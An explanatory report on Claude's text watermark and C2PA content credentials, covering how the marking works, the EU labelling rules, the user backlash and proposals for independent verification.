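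Kirchenbauer and colleagues also described a risk for any detector that relies on recent tokens. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name many times will collect a green token each time and may look watermarked. To prevent this, they prefer that the detector count each repeated phrase only once.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) write in *Watermarks Without Verification* that SynthID-Text belongs to the same family as Aaronson's method in its non-distortionary setting, but behaves more like a green list in its distortionary setting. A valid objection to green lists may therefore not apply to Claude, depending on which setting Anthropic uses.

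### What Anthropic has disclosed about its version

Anthropic says the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, so a marked answer costs the same as an unmarked one. Unusually, outsiders can check these two claims on Claude itself, by examining the characters in its answers and the token counts on their bills. Nemecek and colleagues report that inspections so far have been consistent with Anthropic's account.

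Anthropic also says the effect on speed is negligible, which fits Google DeepMind's measurements. With a 30-layer tournament, Google's open model Gemma 7B took 15.615 milliseconds per token instead of 15.527, an increase of 0.57 per cent. The extra work does not grow with the size of the model, so the percentage increase should be even smaller for a larger one.

Anthropic's description matches the non-distortionary setting, but it has not confirmed how many tokens compete in each match. Nemecek and colleagues list the watermark's configuration, its strength and any entropy cutoff as unknown. Desyatirikov adds to that list the context length, the masking rules, the number of keys and when they change.

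| Setting not disclosed for Claude | Google DeepMind's main experiments | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | 4 tokens | A longer context repeats less often, but each edited word disturbs the g-values of more tokens after it |
| Layers | 30 | More layers give a stronger signal, with diminishing returns |
| Competitors in each match | 2 | More than two give a stronger signal but change the probabilities |
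| Masking | Within one response | A longer memory protects variety but leaves more text unmarked |
| Entropy cutoff | None in the published algorithm | A cutoff would leave the most predictable text without any mark |
| Keys | One key in the published algorithm | Changing keys changes which words the watermark favours, and giving customers separate keys would affect privacy |
| Detector | Bayesian score, usually with 1% false positives | The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and missed texts |

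Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the watermark has an entropy cutoff, which would switch it off whenever the model is sufficiently sure of the next token. The company says "the watermark isn't applied" where an exact output is required, and gives the token after "2 + 2 =" as an example. This could describe a cutoff, or it could loosely describe the ordinary algorithm, which has almost no effect on such a token anyway. The difference is tiny for a single sum, but in a long computer program a cutoff could remove many small pieces of evidence that would otherwise have added up.

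Anthropic's warning about changed sampling settings on six older models probably reflects how it added the watermark to those models. SynthID-Text as published in *Nature* has no such general restriction. The software applies the sampling settings first and then runs the tournament on the remaining probabilities, so it works at any temperature above zero and any top_k of at least two, as long as more than one token is still possible.

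### What a Content Credential contains

For files, Anthropic uses a digital signature instead of a statistical pattern. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the basic unit a manifest. It contains assertions (individual statements about the file), a claim that ties them together, and a signature on the claim.

The assertions can state, among other things, which program made the file and what it did. For AI-generated material, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) recommends c2pa.actions.v2, which records actions such as creating or editing the file, and c2pa.ai-disclosure, which is specifically for disclosing the use of AI. A manifest can also identify the part of an image that an AI system changed. Anthropic's credential records only Claude's involvement, and the company says it contains nothing that identifies the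 user.

The manifest also contains a hash of the file's content. If someone changes the picture but leaves the old credential in place, the hash no longer matches and checking software can report the problem.

### How software checks the signature

Anthropic signs the claim with a private key. The matching public key is in a certificate that accompanies the signature, so anyone can check the signature but only someone with the private key can produce it. SynthID-Text uses the same key for marking and detection, so a person who had that key could both find Claude's watermark and write new text that carried it. This is one reason Anthropic can let everyone check a file while keeping the text watermark key secret. Nemecek and colleagues point to experimental text watermarks that avoid this restriction, because anyone can check them with a public key but can't use that key to forge them.

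Version 2.0 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets out the order of the checks. The software finds the file's current manifest and its claim, then verifies the signature. Next it checks the time-stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It then examines the assertions, then the records of any earlier files that went into this one, and finally the content itself.

Anyone can create a key and sign a false statement, so a valid signature means little if the signer is unknown. C2PA therefore maintains a list of trusted certificate issuers, and software can check whether a signer's certificate traces back to one of them. C2PA (2025) describes a similar list for services that issue time-stamps. A trusted time-stamp shows that the certificate was valid when the company signed the file, so the signature remains useful after the certificate expires. These checks establish only who signed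 the statement and whether the file has changed, so the reader still has to trust the signer to tell the truth.

### Which files carry a credential, and how they lose it

Anthropic names PNG, JPEG and SVG as examples of supported file types. The C2PA standard also covers other formats, including video and audio, but Anthropic may not attach credentials to all of them. If Claude writes a document in an unsupported format, the file has no credential, but the text can still carry the watermark.

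Taking a screenshot of an image or converting it can remove its credential because the software makes a new file from the picture alone. A checker then finds no signature and cannot tell the new file from one that never had a credential. Editing software that supports C2PA can preserve the file's history by adding a new manifest that refers to the old one.

The standard also has a partial remedy for lost metadata. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes "Durable Content Credentials", which combine the signed metadata with a watermark or a fingerprint of the content. If the metadata is lost, software can use the watermark or fingerprint to find a stored copy of the credential.

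Anthropic has not announced anything of this kind for images, and its August explanation says the credential "is not embedded or hidden". Neither that explanation nor the company's help page says how its images meet the Code's usual requirement of both metadata and a watermark.

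## The case for marking Claude's output

Bontcheva and colleagues set out the EU's argument for watermarks in the Code's recitals, the opening statements that give its reasons. They start from the point that AI systems can produce large quantities of synthetic content that people find increasingly hard to distinguish from human work. The risks they name are misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation, the deception of consumers and a general loss of trust in information.

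Experiments suggest that people struggle to recognise AI-generated text unaided. Hello Partner's trade-press article *Anthropic Introduces AI Content Watermark* cites research published by the Association for Computing Machinery in 2025, in which people recognised AI-generated content only 51 per cent of the time. It also cites an August 2026 study in which 1,682 adults did "no better than chance" at telling human stories from AI ones. Experienced readers may do better. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who defended the watermark in *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good*, thinks many people already recognise Claude's prose easily. A watermark is still useful to them because it gives a measurable result, and an impression of style is hard to prove to anyone else.

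Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read, especially if it can shape public debate. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026) reproduces her statement. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the Code's rules for providers, said in the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1* that he hopes the Code will help counter disinformation by making the origin of online content easier to recognise.

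Watermarking addresses disinformation only indirectly, because a watermark shows where a text came from, not whether it is true. It would help most against large-scale manipulation, where one operator passes off thousands of generated comments as the views of separate people.

It makes sense to put the duty on the provider, which can mark the text as the model produces it. Readers can't add a mark to text they receive, and people who publish generated text may want to hide its origin.

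### What people could do with the mark

For the CNN article *What does it mean to put a 'watermark' on AI text?*, Kaur asked several academics why the origin of a text matters. Sarah Fisher, a philosopher at Cardiff University, gave the example of a professor who needs to know whether a student worked out an argument or handed in whatever Claude produced. Publishers and book buyers also have reason to know, because society values human artistic expression differently from AI output.

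Daniel Susser, a philosopher at Cornell University, sees more use for watermarks in measuring how much AI text is in circulation. He compares this to testing wastewater for Covid-19, which shows how common the virus is in a town without identifying anyone who has it. The idea has a statistical advantage too, since a detector that is too unreliable to judge one essay can still give a good estimate for a large collection. If the detector flags a share f of the texts, wrongly flags a share a of unmarked texts and correctly flags a share b of marked ones, then

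share of marked texts = (f − a) / (b − a)

Suppose a watermark detector flags 12 per cent of a large sample of articles, and is known to flag 1 per cent of unmarked articles and 80 per cent of marked ones. The true share of marked articles is then about 14 per cent, and nobody has to accuse a particular author. The calculation requires good estimates of both error rates for the kind of text in the sample, but the Code does not oblige providers to publish them.

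Gili Vidan, a historian of computing at Cornell, compared AI watermarks to those on banknotes in comments to Kaur. In the 1980s, banks feared that colour printers and photocopiers would produce so many convincing forgeries that people would begin to doubt all money. The United States responded by adding watermarks to its notes. Vidan thinks AI watermarks could address a similar problem in the media, where people who believe much of what they see is synthetic begin to question everything.

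The comparison with banknotes explains why honest writers might benefit from marks on other people's text. But a banknote's watermark identifies genuine notes, while Claude's identifies generated text. Text without a watermark may be human or may come from a model that doesn't mark its output, so AI watermarks could restore trust in unmarked text only if nearly all generated text carried a detectable mark.

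### Anthropic's argument that readers lose nothing

Anthropic describes the public benefit of marking only briefly. In its help-centre article, it writes that signals about where content comes from can give people "useful context", and then mentions its legal obligations. In its August explanation, it mostly argues that marking does no harm.

Anthropic's comparison with a game of Monopoly is central to that argument. The players take their rolls from the digits of pi instead of dice, starting at a random place such as the 1,012,845th decimal. The digits have no connection with who owns which street, so the change doesn't help or hurt any player.

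Someone who later checks the record, however, can get strong evidence that the moves came from pi. If the checker knows where in pi the game began, the chance that ordinary dice would match the first three moves is 1 in 216, and for ten moves it is 1 in about 60 million. Claude's watermark gives much weaker evidence per word, but it builds up in the same way. The main difference is that anyone can look up pi, while Anthropic keeps its key secret.

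Mowshowitz points out that true randomness is inconvenient to obtain, so the software that picks a language model's tokens usually relies on pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates by a fixed procedure. On this view, the watermark replaces one calculated sequence with another that Anthropic can recalculate later.

### Anthropic's assurances

Anthropic makes five main promises about the text watermark:

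1. The watermark is imperceptible. Readers cannot tell a marked answer from an unmarked one.
2. It has no practical effect on quality. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, and it also cites Google DeepMind's tests with Gemini users and human raters.
3. It adds no hidden characters and needs no extra tokens, so marked text costs no more to produce.
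4. It contains no identifying information. Nothing in the watermark or its key would allow anyone to recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat.
5. It will probably survive light editing, at least in part, but not a complete rewrite that replaces every word.

Anthropic's August explanation says the watermark has no "practical impact" on quality, while its help-centre article says the watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response. The August wording is more cautious and easier to defend. The key can lead Claude to write "grey" where another random number would have produced "overcast", so a particular answer may well differ from what the user would otherwise have received. The mathematics guarantees only that these differences don't make answers worse on average.

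Anthropic adds that it is "arguable" whether text is still AI-generated after a complete rewrite. That is reasonable if a person has rethought and reworded the piece, but much less convincing if another AI model rewrote it.

### The limits Anthropic admits

Anthropic describes a positive result as "not fully conclusive". People use Claude to proofread, summarise or convert material from elsewhere, and they may later cut marked text or combine it with other writing. A mark also doesn't establish who owns a text or is legally responsible for it.

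A negative result proves even less, because the text may be too short, too factual or too heavily edited for detection, or may come from a model without Anthropic's watermark. Text in which Claude corrected only grammar and punctuation often has no detectable watermark either, because nearly all the words are still the writer's.

These admissions are part of the case for marking, because an employer or teacher who has read them has no excuse for treating a positive result as proof of cheating. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, Lilian Edwards (2026), an honorary professor at the University of Glasgow who writes on internet law, calls Anthropic "admirably upfront" about them. She regards the conclusions that other people draw from a watermark as mainly a problem of social norms. That is fair to Anthropic, but the admissions do little to help a writer whose editor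 hasn't read them.

Edwards also defends marking text that Claude only helped to write. In her view, Article 50(2) exists to alert people that a text may be "artificially generated or manipulated", not to tell them who wrote it, and the duty would be nearly useless if it covered only text that was entirely AI-generated. However, she doubts that labelling duties achieve much, because ordinary people comply with them but unscrupulous people evade them, as happened with compulsory labels on spam.

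### The experts who answered the charge about quality

John Gruber (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that a writing tool should not sacrifice any quality to embed hidden clues. When a reader asked Aaronson about this, he replied that Gruber had misunderstood how language models choose words. Gruber's complaint assumes that the watermark alters an original text, but according to Aaronson, there was only "a cloud of probabilities" until the software drew one version from it.

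Even a short text can be worded in many acceptable ways. Every's 55-word sample had eight places where a similar word would have worked. With just two options at each place, that paragraph has 2⁸ = 256 acceptable versions, and ten such paragraphs together have 2⁸⁰, more than a trillion trillion. Aaronson argues that with so many versions of about equal quality, a watermark can influence which one the model produces without an ordinary user noticing.

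Alex Meiburg explained the argument without formulas in a comment on Aaronson's post. Suppose the model writes two candidates for every sentence and a coin toss decides which to keep. The text is no better or worse on average than if the model had written one candidate each time. If a secret rule that depends on the previous sentence replaces the coin toss, the reader still gets one of two sentences that the model would plausibly have written, but someone who knows the rule can check whether the text follows it suspiciously often.

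The argument fails if the rule has anything to do with quality. Meiburg's simplest rule depends on whether a sentence has an odd or even number of words, and one kind might tend to be slightly worse. The real rule therefore has to be so complicated that it favors text effectively at random, and SynthID-Text uses a hash function to achieve this. The argument also doesn't cover watermarks that change the average probabilities, such as green lists, but Anthropic's description suggests that Claude's isn't one of them.

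Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the group that drafted the Code's rules for providers, told the news site Euractiv that marking reduces quality only in very short texts. She said the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens for this reason. Pedreschi agreed with her, and a Commission spokesperson also denied that the rules make AI writing worse, according to Uuk's summary of the article.

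Bontcheva's defence concedes more than Aaronson's, because it allows that watermarking may make short texts worse. If a watermark leaves the average probabilities unchanged, a short answer should be as good as a long one, though its watermark is harder to detect because there are fewer words to count. The Code justifies special treatment for short text by the reliability of detection and doesn't mention quality. Anthropic says it marks all text from supported models, with no minimum length, so if Bontcheva is right, watermarking could lower the quality of Claude's brief answers.

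None of these experts is neutral, since Aaronson invented the approach and Bontcheva and Pedreschi helped write the Code. But anyone can check the mathematics, so Aaronson's argument doesn't depend on his authority. Mowshowitz also quotes the researcher David Manheim, who says that Google DeepMind started using the method a year after Aaronson developed it and that nobody noticed. Google DeepMind's controlled comparisons are better evidence than this, because few Gemini users knew there was anything to look for.

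### Why a removable mark might still be useful

Aaronson admits that people can remove the watermark by translating the text into French and back, having an open model paraphrase it, or asking for an emoji between the words and then deleting the emojis. Mowshowitz worries most that the worst offenders will remove it and then present the unmarked text as evidence of innocence.

He still expects the watermark to do more good than harm, because most people won't make the effort to remove it. Anyone can already run an essay through Pangram and keep revising it until it passes as human, but he observes that almost nobody does and that people get caught. That observation is biased, since nobody hears about those who succeed. His stronger point is that someone who deliberately strips a watermark can hardly claim to have used AI innocently. Edwards likewise expects lawyers to treat the use of a removal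 tool as "quite a smoking gun".

Defenders also argue for making watermarks compulsory. OpenAI held back its watermark partly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor without one. A company takes that risk if it is the only one to mark its text, while the benefit goes to teachers, publishers and readers who may not be its customers. A law that binds all the competitors removes much of the risk. Aaronson had hoped that California would pass such a law, but he says the state left out text. He ended his account of Anthropic's decision by thanking the EU.

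Aaronson and Mowshowitz assumed in August that anyone would be able to use Anthropic's detector. Aaronson contrasted this with Google, whose tight restrictions had made its watermark of little use to colleagues checking whether students were cheating. In early December, Anthropic was taking applications from educational organisations, but individual readers still could not check a text.

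## The objections of Claude's users

Anthropic announced the watermark in a help-centre article that did not explain how it would work. The blogger John Gruber criticised this omission on 11 August in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’ Without Explaining How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* (2026). A day later, Graham Barlow noted in TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* that Anthropic had released neither the exact algorithm nor a detector. The company published its explanation on 14 August, after many users had made up their minds.

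In the meantime, people guessed how the mark would work. Gruber supposed that Anthropic would insert invisible characters into the text, because he took literally the company's statement that the mark would not change "the meaning, quality, or readability" of an answer. His guess was reasonable. Nemecek and colleagues recall that in 2025 people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI described as a by-product of training.

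Users complained mostly on X, Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News. Greater Belize Media's *Claude’s New Watermark Has Users Seeing Red* singled out software developers and editors among the critics, and Forbes, as quoted on the news forum Slashdot, wrote of a "firestorm on X". Nemecek and colleagues put the number of participants in the thousands and believe the backlash is the largest real-world test so far of how the public reacts to AI watermarking.

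### Cancelled subscriptions

Business Insider reported on 14 August that dozens of people had posted on X that they cancelled Claude because of the watermark. According to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026), Business Insider also spoke to four people who had cancelled, some of whom shared their cancellation confirmations.

One of the four was Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), gives his reasons. He had paid for Claude Max, which starts at $100 a month, and used it mainly for programming, but also for research and revision at work. He feared that the mark would stay in text he had written himself, even if Claude had only translated it, checked the spelling or corrected the citations. That could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict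 rules on AI. He was moving to the coding tool Cursor and to Grok, a rival model.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* describes John Ennis as a maths and AI influencer. He posted a screenshot of his cancellation on 15 August and blamed the "ridiculous watermark idea". Ubergizmo's *Claude AI faces wave of cancellations over new invisible watermark feature* (2026) reports that he expected leaving to hurt his engagement, since "Claude complaint posts always do well".

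The users who cancelled in August left over an announcement, before any Claude model had produced marked text, so their cancellations can't be evidence that Claude's writing had become worse. Leaving that early may still be sensible for someone who delivers work to clients.

None of these reports gives a figure for lost customers. Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not risen since the announcement, but it gave no numbers and was speaking only days later, before many subscribers would have reached their next renewal. Posts on X are also a poor measure. Gizmodo pointed out that people regularly announce there that they are leaving one AI company or another, and that some of those leaving Claude also cited an unrelated newspaper story. If a hundred people had cancelled Max at its starting price, Anthropic would have lost $10,000 a month, which is little for a company that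 already had 300,000 business customers in September 2025.

The complaint continued after August. On 18 September, InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026), an article from Ukraine on why paying users were leaving Claude, named hidden marking as one of the main reasons. It also listed usage limits and new restrictions on outside agent software, but didn't say how many users had left for any of these reasons. So there is no sign of a mass exodus, though a modest loss could have gone unreported.

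### A tool that serves someone else

Gruber followed his first post with a much longer one on the weekend after Anthropic's explanation. Much of it concerns quality, but his best argument would hold even if the watermark made nothing worse. He accepts that a model has to trade the quality of its writing against speed and cost, because he benefits from all three. He objects that the watermark serves a third party and does nothing for him, yet it now affects which words he gets from a tool he pays for, even in a private conversation that nobody else will read.

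M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, also thought marking private text was the bigger problem. He called it "subversion at scale" and a bad precedent. He rejected the defence that nobody will notice, saying that this makes it worse.

Even if marked answers are exactly as good as unmarked ones on average, a customer can still object to a supplier that builds a hidden function into a product for somebody else's benefit and offers no way to switch it off. The best reply is that the customer loses very little, because the watermark replaces random numbers that did not benefit the customer either. Whether that is enough depends on how much weight one gives to consent when the harm is close to zero, and people disagree about that outside AI too.

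Gruber's example is less convincing than his principle. He says that if a watermarked chatbot writes "mango and bananas", the reader can no longer know whether it chose "bananas" over "pineapple" because the word was better or because the watermark key made it more likely. But readers could never know that the model had picked the best word, because chance also settles many such choices in unmarked text.

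404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* ends up close to this point. The writer began the article angry about the watermark but realised partway through that the real problem was AI-generated text itself. In examples from Google's quality study, one version of an answer has "respiratory failure" where the other has "cessation of breathing", and no writer's intention explains either choice. The writer was still angry about the attitude behind Anthropic's explanation, which said that code often needs an "exact output" but that in ordinary sentences it often makes little difference which of two words comes next. The journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis objected to the same attitude in *Words Matter. Damnit*, accusing the company of devaluing writing. Michael Lopp, another blogger, called the plan "aggressively writer-hostile" in a post that Gruber quotes,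 although he sympathised with anyone who has to deal with EU regulators.

In Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response*, Alexander Cui, head of research at the AI-detection company GPTZero, agreed that output quality "does subtly decrease" with watermarking, though he said most users probably wouldn't notice. The article gives no measurement to support this.

The lack of an opt-out especially angered people outside Europe. One user on X asked why a non-EU citizen with a paid subscription should have their work marked. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, was puzzled that Anthropic hadn't restricted the watermark to users in the EU. He thought it could have, because the software adds the watermark while the model is writing, without any retraining.

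### Code, secrecy and the writer's own words

Programmers worried that the watermark would damage their code, since a wrong token can break a program. Anthropic replied that the watermark in code uses only arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments. According to Ubergizmo, some programmers also feared that clients would question who had written a program if Claude had merely checked its syntax. The European Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty, although Nemecek and colleagues write that code is subject to the same duty as other output.

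Others feared surveillance, because a hidden signal that only one company can read could in principle hold more than the company admits, such as an account number. Anthropic denies that its watermark identifies anyone, but users cannot check this. Gruber objected most to the secrecy. As long as only Anthropic has the key, he argued, nobody else can tell whether the text they are reading, quoting or writing contains the mark. He quotes another blogger, Jeff Gamet, who wondered whether his own post would count as AI-generated because he had pasted in a passage from Anthropic's website. A short quotation in a long article would add little to a detector's score, but in August Gamet had no detector to check his post with.

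The objection with the most direct practical consequences came from people who write their own text and have Claude correct it. Axios gave the example of a communications team that uses Claude to tidy up or translate a press release and so puts an AI signature on it. Some users feared a permanent "scarlet letter". Edwards reports that fiction writers were especially vocal about the risk to their reputations, given the current hostility to low-quality AI content. In its strongest form, the objection applies even if the detector works perfectly, because an editor or examiner who sees the result will conclude that Claude wrote text it had only processed. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* agrees with the frustrated users on this point, because a watermark can't show how someone used AI or whether they deserve blame for it.

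Edwards advises anyone whose reputation could not survive a Claude watermark not to use Claude even for part of their work. That may be practical for a novelist, but it is harsher on someone who writes in a second language and relies on Claude to correct their grammar.

According to Gizmodo, some users who raised this fear admitted that they did not want clients or teachers who expected human work to find out that AI had done it. Sean Goedecke, a software developer who thought the backlash overblown, argued that the watermark would change little even for them, because a suspicious reader could already paste their text into the AI detector Pangram and because a watermark gives only a probability. His second point underrates the watermark, since a strong match over a long unedited text would be much harder to dispute than a judgement about style.

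### Claims that contradict each other

In September, Nemecek and colleagues reduced the users' side of the argument to four claims:

1. The watermark makes the output worse.
2. It secretly encodes identifying information and so enables surveillance.
3. People can easily remove it, so it is useless.
4. People effectively cannot remove it, so nobody can escape it.

They put each claim in its strongest recurring form, drawing on press coverage and widely read discussions. They did not survey users systematically and make no claim about how common each view was, but they still call the fear about code the most prominent objection, without a count to support that.

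In the same discussions, people argued that the watermark was pointless because it could be removed and dangerous because it was permanent. Nemecek and colleagues point out that these claims cannot both be true. In their view, published research contradicts both, because the mark tends to survive light editing but not thorough rewording.

James Padolsey, a developer whose essay *Anthropic's Weak Watermarks Appease a Weak Law* Gruber quotes at length, made a version of the complaint that avoids the contradiction. He argued that the mark is broad enough to implicate people who use Claude harmlessly and see no reason to remove it, yet anyone who sets out to deceive can get rid of it by recomposing the text. He also objected to the idea behind the law. Nobody treats a sum as suspect because a calculator produced it, he wrote, and he saw no principled reason to start once a tool can compose whole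 sentences. The comparison has a weakness, since people seldom care who worked out a sum, but a teacher usually cares who wrote an essay. Padolsey also has a stake in the issue, because he runs a web service that rewrites AI-sounding text as plain prose.

### The removal tool on GitHub

Within a week of the announcement, a program said to remove Claude's watermark had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. By 19 August it had more than 14,000, according to *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anyone with a free account can star a program to bookmark it, so the figure measures interest in the idea and doesn't show how many people used the program or paid for Claude.

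It also does not show that the program worked. Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it did. Such evidence could hardly have existed for Claude in August, because Anthropic had not yet released a marked model and outsiders had no detector that could confirm a removal. Other tools followed. Nemecek and colleagues cite an article from the security news site BleepingComputer whose headline said that almost none of them could prove they worked.

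The program's author, Guillaume Meyer, says he didn't write it to help people commit fraud or hide copyright infringement. Edwards reports that Meyer objects to how Anthropic marks text and prefers signed metadata such as C2PA. She also prefers it for images, but text loses its metadata when pasted, so Meyer's method would leave most of what people copy from a chat window unmarked.

Edwards thinks Meyer is not breaking the AI Act, because its marking duties bind the providers of AI systems, not outside developers. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers to bypass its "protective measures". A court might stretch that phrase to cover the tool, but she doubts that the company would want the extra hostility a lawsuit would bring. She also thinks a prosecutor would struggle to prove the intent required for the British offence of supplying tools for unauthorised access to computers.

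### What OpenAI decided in 2024

OpenAI had foreseen several of these objections two years earlier. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had built a text watermark for ChatGPT but was withholding it (summarised in *Openai chatgpt text watermark cheat detection tool*, a reposted article from The Verge). According to internal documents, the method was 99.9 per cent effective. But in an OpenAI survey, almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if the company introduced watermarking.

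OpenAI confirmed the project in a blog post and gave other reasons for caution. It said the watermark resisted tampering such as paraphrasing, but that bad actors could trivially get around it by rewording the text with another model. It also feared that marking would stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native speakers. Nemecek and colleagues warn that a detector that wrongly flagged only one human text in a thousand would still flag 10,000 out of every ten million.

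The survey seems to predict a far larger reaction than the one Anthropic reported, but the two are hard to compare. People who say they would use a product less may not do so, and using it less doesn't mean cancelling it. Also, unhappy users in 2024 could have moved to a competitor that had no duty to mark text, but users who now leave Claude for Grok or a Chinese model may find that the EU's marking duty applies there too.

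OpenAI has since signed the EU Code. In a support document that Gruber quoted in August, it said it aimed to extend its marks "to all modalities including text". It had not broadly deployed a text watermark in ChatGPT by then, according to Tom's Guide. Gruber noticed that OpenAI's wording would let it mark text only when a user asks, and urged the company to promise to do so. OpenAI could hardly keep that promise for users in the EU, because Article 50(2) doesn't make marking depend on the user's wishes.

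Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 with the method that Anthropic later adapted, and Edwards finds it strange that there was no similar outcry. One possible reason is that Google published its algorithm and a comparison of about 20 million responses in *Nature*, while Anthropic's customers heard that a hidden mark was coming before they got an explanation. Claude may also have more users who write or program for a living, though the reports on the backlash give no figures.

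### Anthropic's reply and the autumn

Anthropic answered the main complaints on 14 August with assurances about quality, cost and privacy. It said the watermark did not use hidden characters, which had been the most common guess about the method. It partly conceded the objection to the watermark's worldwide scope, saying that it did not "yet have a durable way" to limit the watermark by region and would continue to evaluate other approaches. It did not offer an opt-out.

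In its explanation, Anthropic used "grey" and "overcast" to show how harmless the word choices are. Gruber and 404 Media both cited the example as proof that the company thinks words are interchangeable.

Anthropic went ahead as planned. Customers who disliked the watermark could at first keep using an older model without it, but the company removed nearly all of that option over the autumn by extending the marking to models from before August. By September, Nemecek and colleagues had moved on from the cancellations and were arguing that outsiders could not verify the users' claims or Anthropic's assurances, and that people will assume the worst when they cannot test the assurances they are given.

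## The case for marking that outsiders can check

Nemecek and colleagues, of Case Western Reserve University in the United States, object to how much outsiders have to take on trust, not to watermarking itself. Anthropic chose the watermark, sets the detector's threshold, decides who may use the detector and would rule on any dispute about a result. The complaint still applied in late November, when Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people could not test for the mark.

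### What it would take to settle each claim

Nemecek and colleagues asked what evidence would settle each of the users' four claims, Anthropic's five assurances, and the worries about false alarms and non-native speakers that OpenAI had raised in 2024. Some can be settled with public tools alone, others require Anthropic's cooperation, and a few require institutions that don't exist yet.

| Disputed question about Claude | Evidence that would settle it | Who could produce it |
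|---|---|---|
| Does the watermark add hidden characters or extra tokens? | The characters in Claude's answers and the token counts | Anyone |
| Does it lower quality, and can readers notice it? | Answers from the same model with and without the watermark | Anthropic |
| How much editing removes it? | A standard set of edits, run against Claude's own detector | Outside testers, if Anthropic gives them a detector that shows scores |
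| How often does the detector flag human writing that Claude edited? | The same detector, run on such texts | Outside testers, on the same condition |
| Does marking burden non-native speakers more? | Results for each language and group of users | Anthropic |
| How many unmarked texts does the detector wrongly flag? | Its threshold and its error rates at large scale | Anthropic, with an outside body to check the figures |
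| Does the watermark identify users? | An audit of how Anthropic assigns its keys | An independent auditor |

Outsiders can settle only the first of these questions for Claude itself without help. They can learn much more about SynthID-Text as Google DeepMind published it, because anyone can run the public code on an open model and measure quality or resistance to editing. Nemecek and colleagues did this with two models, but they warn that such results describe the method and not Claude. Anthropic has not confirmed that it uses the non-distortionary setting, so even careful results that are right for an open model could be wrong for Claude.

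The claim that watermarking always damages prose is false if watermarking does no damage on even one open model. Anthropic's assurance, however, is about its own product, so experiments on other models can make it more believable but can't confirm it.

For a few weeks in the autumn, outsiders could do some testing without Anthropic's cooperation. The company was adding the watermark to models already on sale, so anyone who had saved answers from Sonnet 5 could later give the marked version the same prompts. Desyatirikov did this to look for the watermark itself. Outsiders could have tested quality the same way, although Anthropic did not say whether it had changed anything else about the model in the meantime. Nearly all the models now carry the watermark, so that opportunity has almost gone.

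Nemecek and colleagues think it is rational for users to assume the worst in these conditions, and blame the August backlash on the lack of evidence, not on public misunderstanding. That is probably only part of the explanation. Gemini's watermark was about as hard for outsiders to check, but it caused no comparable outcry. Some objections would also remain whatever a test showed, such as Gruber's objection to a tool that serves a third party.

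### Five requirements and who would have to meet them

Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies:

1. Anthropic would release matched outputs, meaning answers from the same model with and without the watermark. It would also provide a detector that shows its score and the thresholds behind each verdict.
2. Anthropic would disclose its settings, including the strength of the watermark, any entropy cutoff, and how much of each type of output falls below that cutoff.
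3. An accredited auditor would examine how Anthropic creates, assigns and changes its keys. Anthropic can grant access, but someone else has to accredit the auditor. Detection would also get published error rates and a way to contest a result without relying on Anthropic alone.
4. Standards bodies or the European Commission would establish a shared evaluation protocol. Existing benchmarks use different text lengths, edits and false-positive rates, so the same watermark can pass one and fail another.
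5. The providers would jointly agree on interoperable detection, so that anyone checking a text could send it to each company's detector in the same way and get back a score with stated error rates. Each company could keep its own method and keys.

Anthropic could meet the first two requirements by itself. Generating matched outputs takes little more than a configuration change, so Nemecek and colleagues regard not providing them as a choice. On 3 December, Anthropic's help page contained neither matched outputs nor the watermark's settings, and still promised "more detailed technical guidance".

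A shared protocol is further off. Article 50(7) of the AI Act lets the Commission impose common rules if it finds the Code inadequate, but in July it found the Code adequate. A protocol could also come through the Code, which lets the AI Office endorse benchmarks after consulting the AI Board and a task force of signatories.

The Code sets an interoperability deadline in February 2027, so Nemecek and colleagues are too hard on it when they write that it contains nothing specific about coordination between providers. The deadline covers part of this, though it doesn't require signatories to state error rates with each result. Source code needs no mark, so their concern that an entropy cutoff could silently leave it unmarked also matters less than they suppose, but the concern is reasonable for factual prose.

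### Why a mark does not prove authorship

Even a thoroughly audited detector would show only that Claude had processed a text. Anthropic says this too, but United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that a professor, a hiring manager or a court will not read the company's help centre before acting on a result. The article gives document formatting as an example. If someone asks Claude to restructure a report, it may rewrite every sentence, and the result can carry the watermark even though all the ideas are the person's. If a tool changes only the headings, there is no new text to mark.

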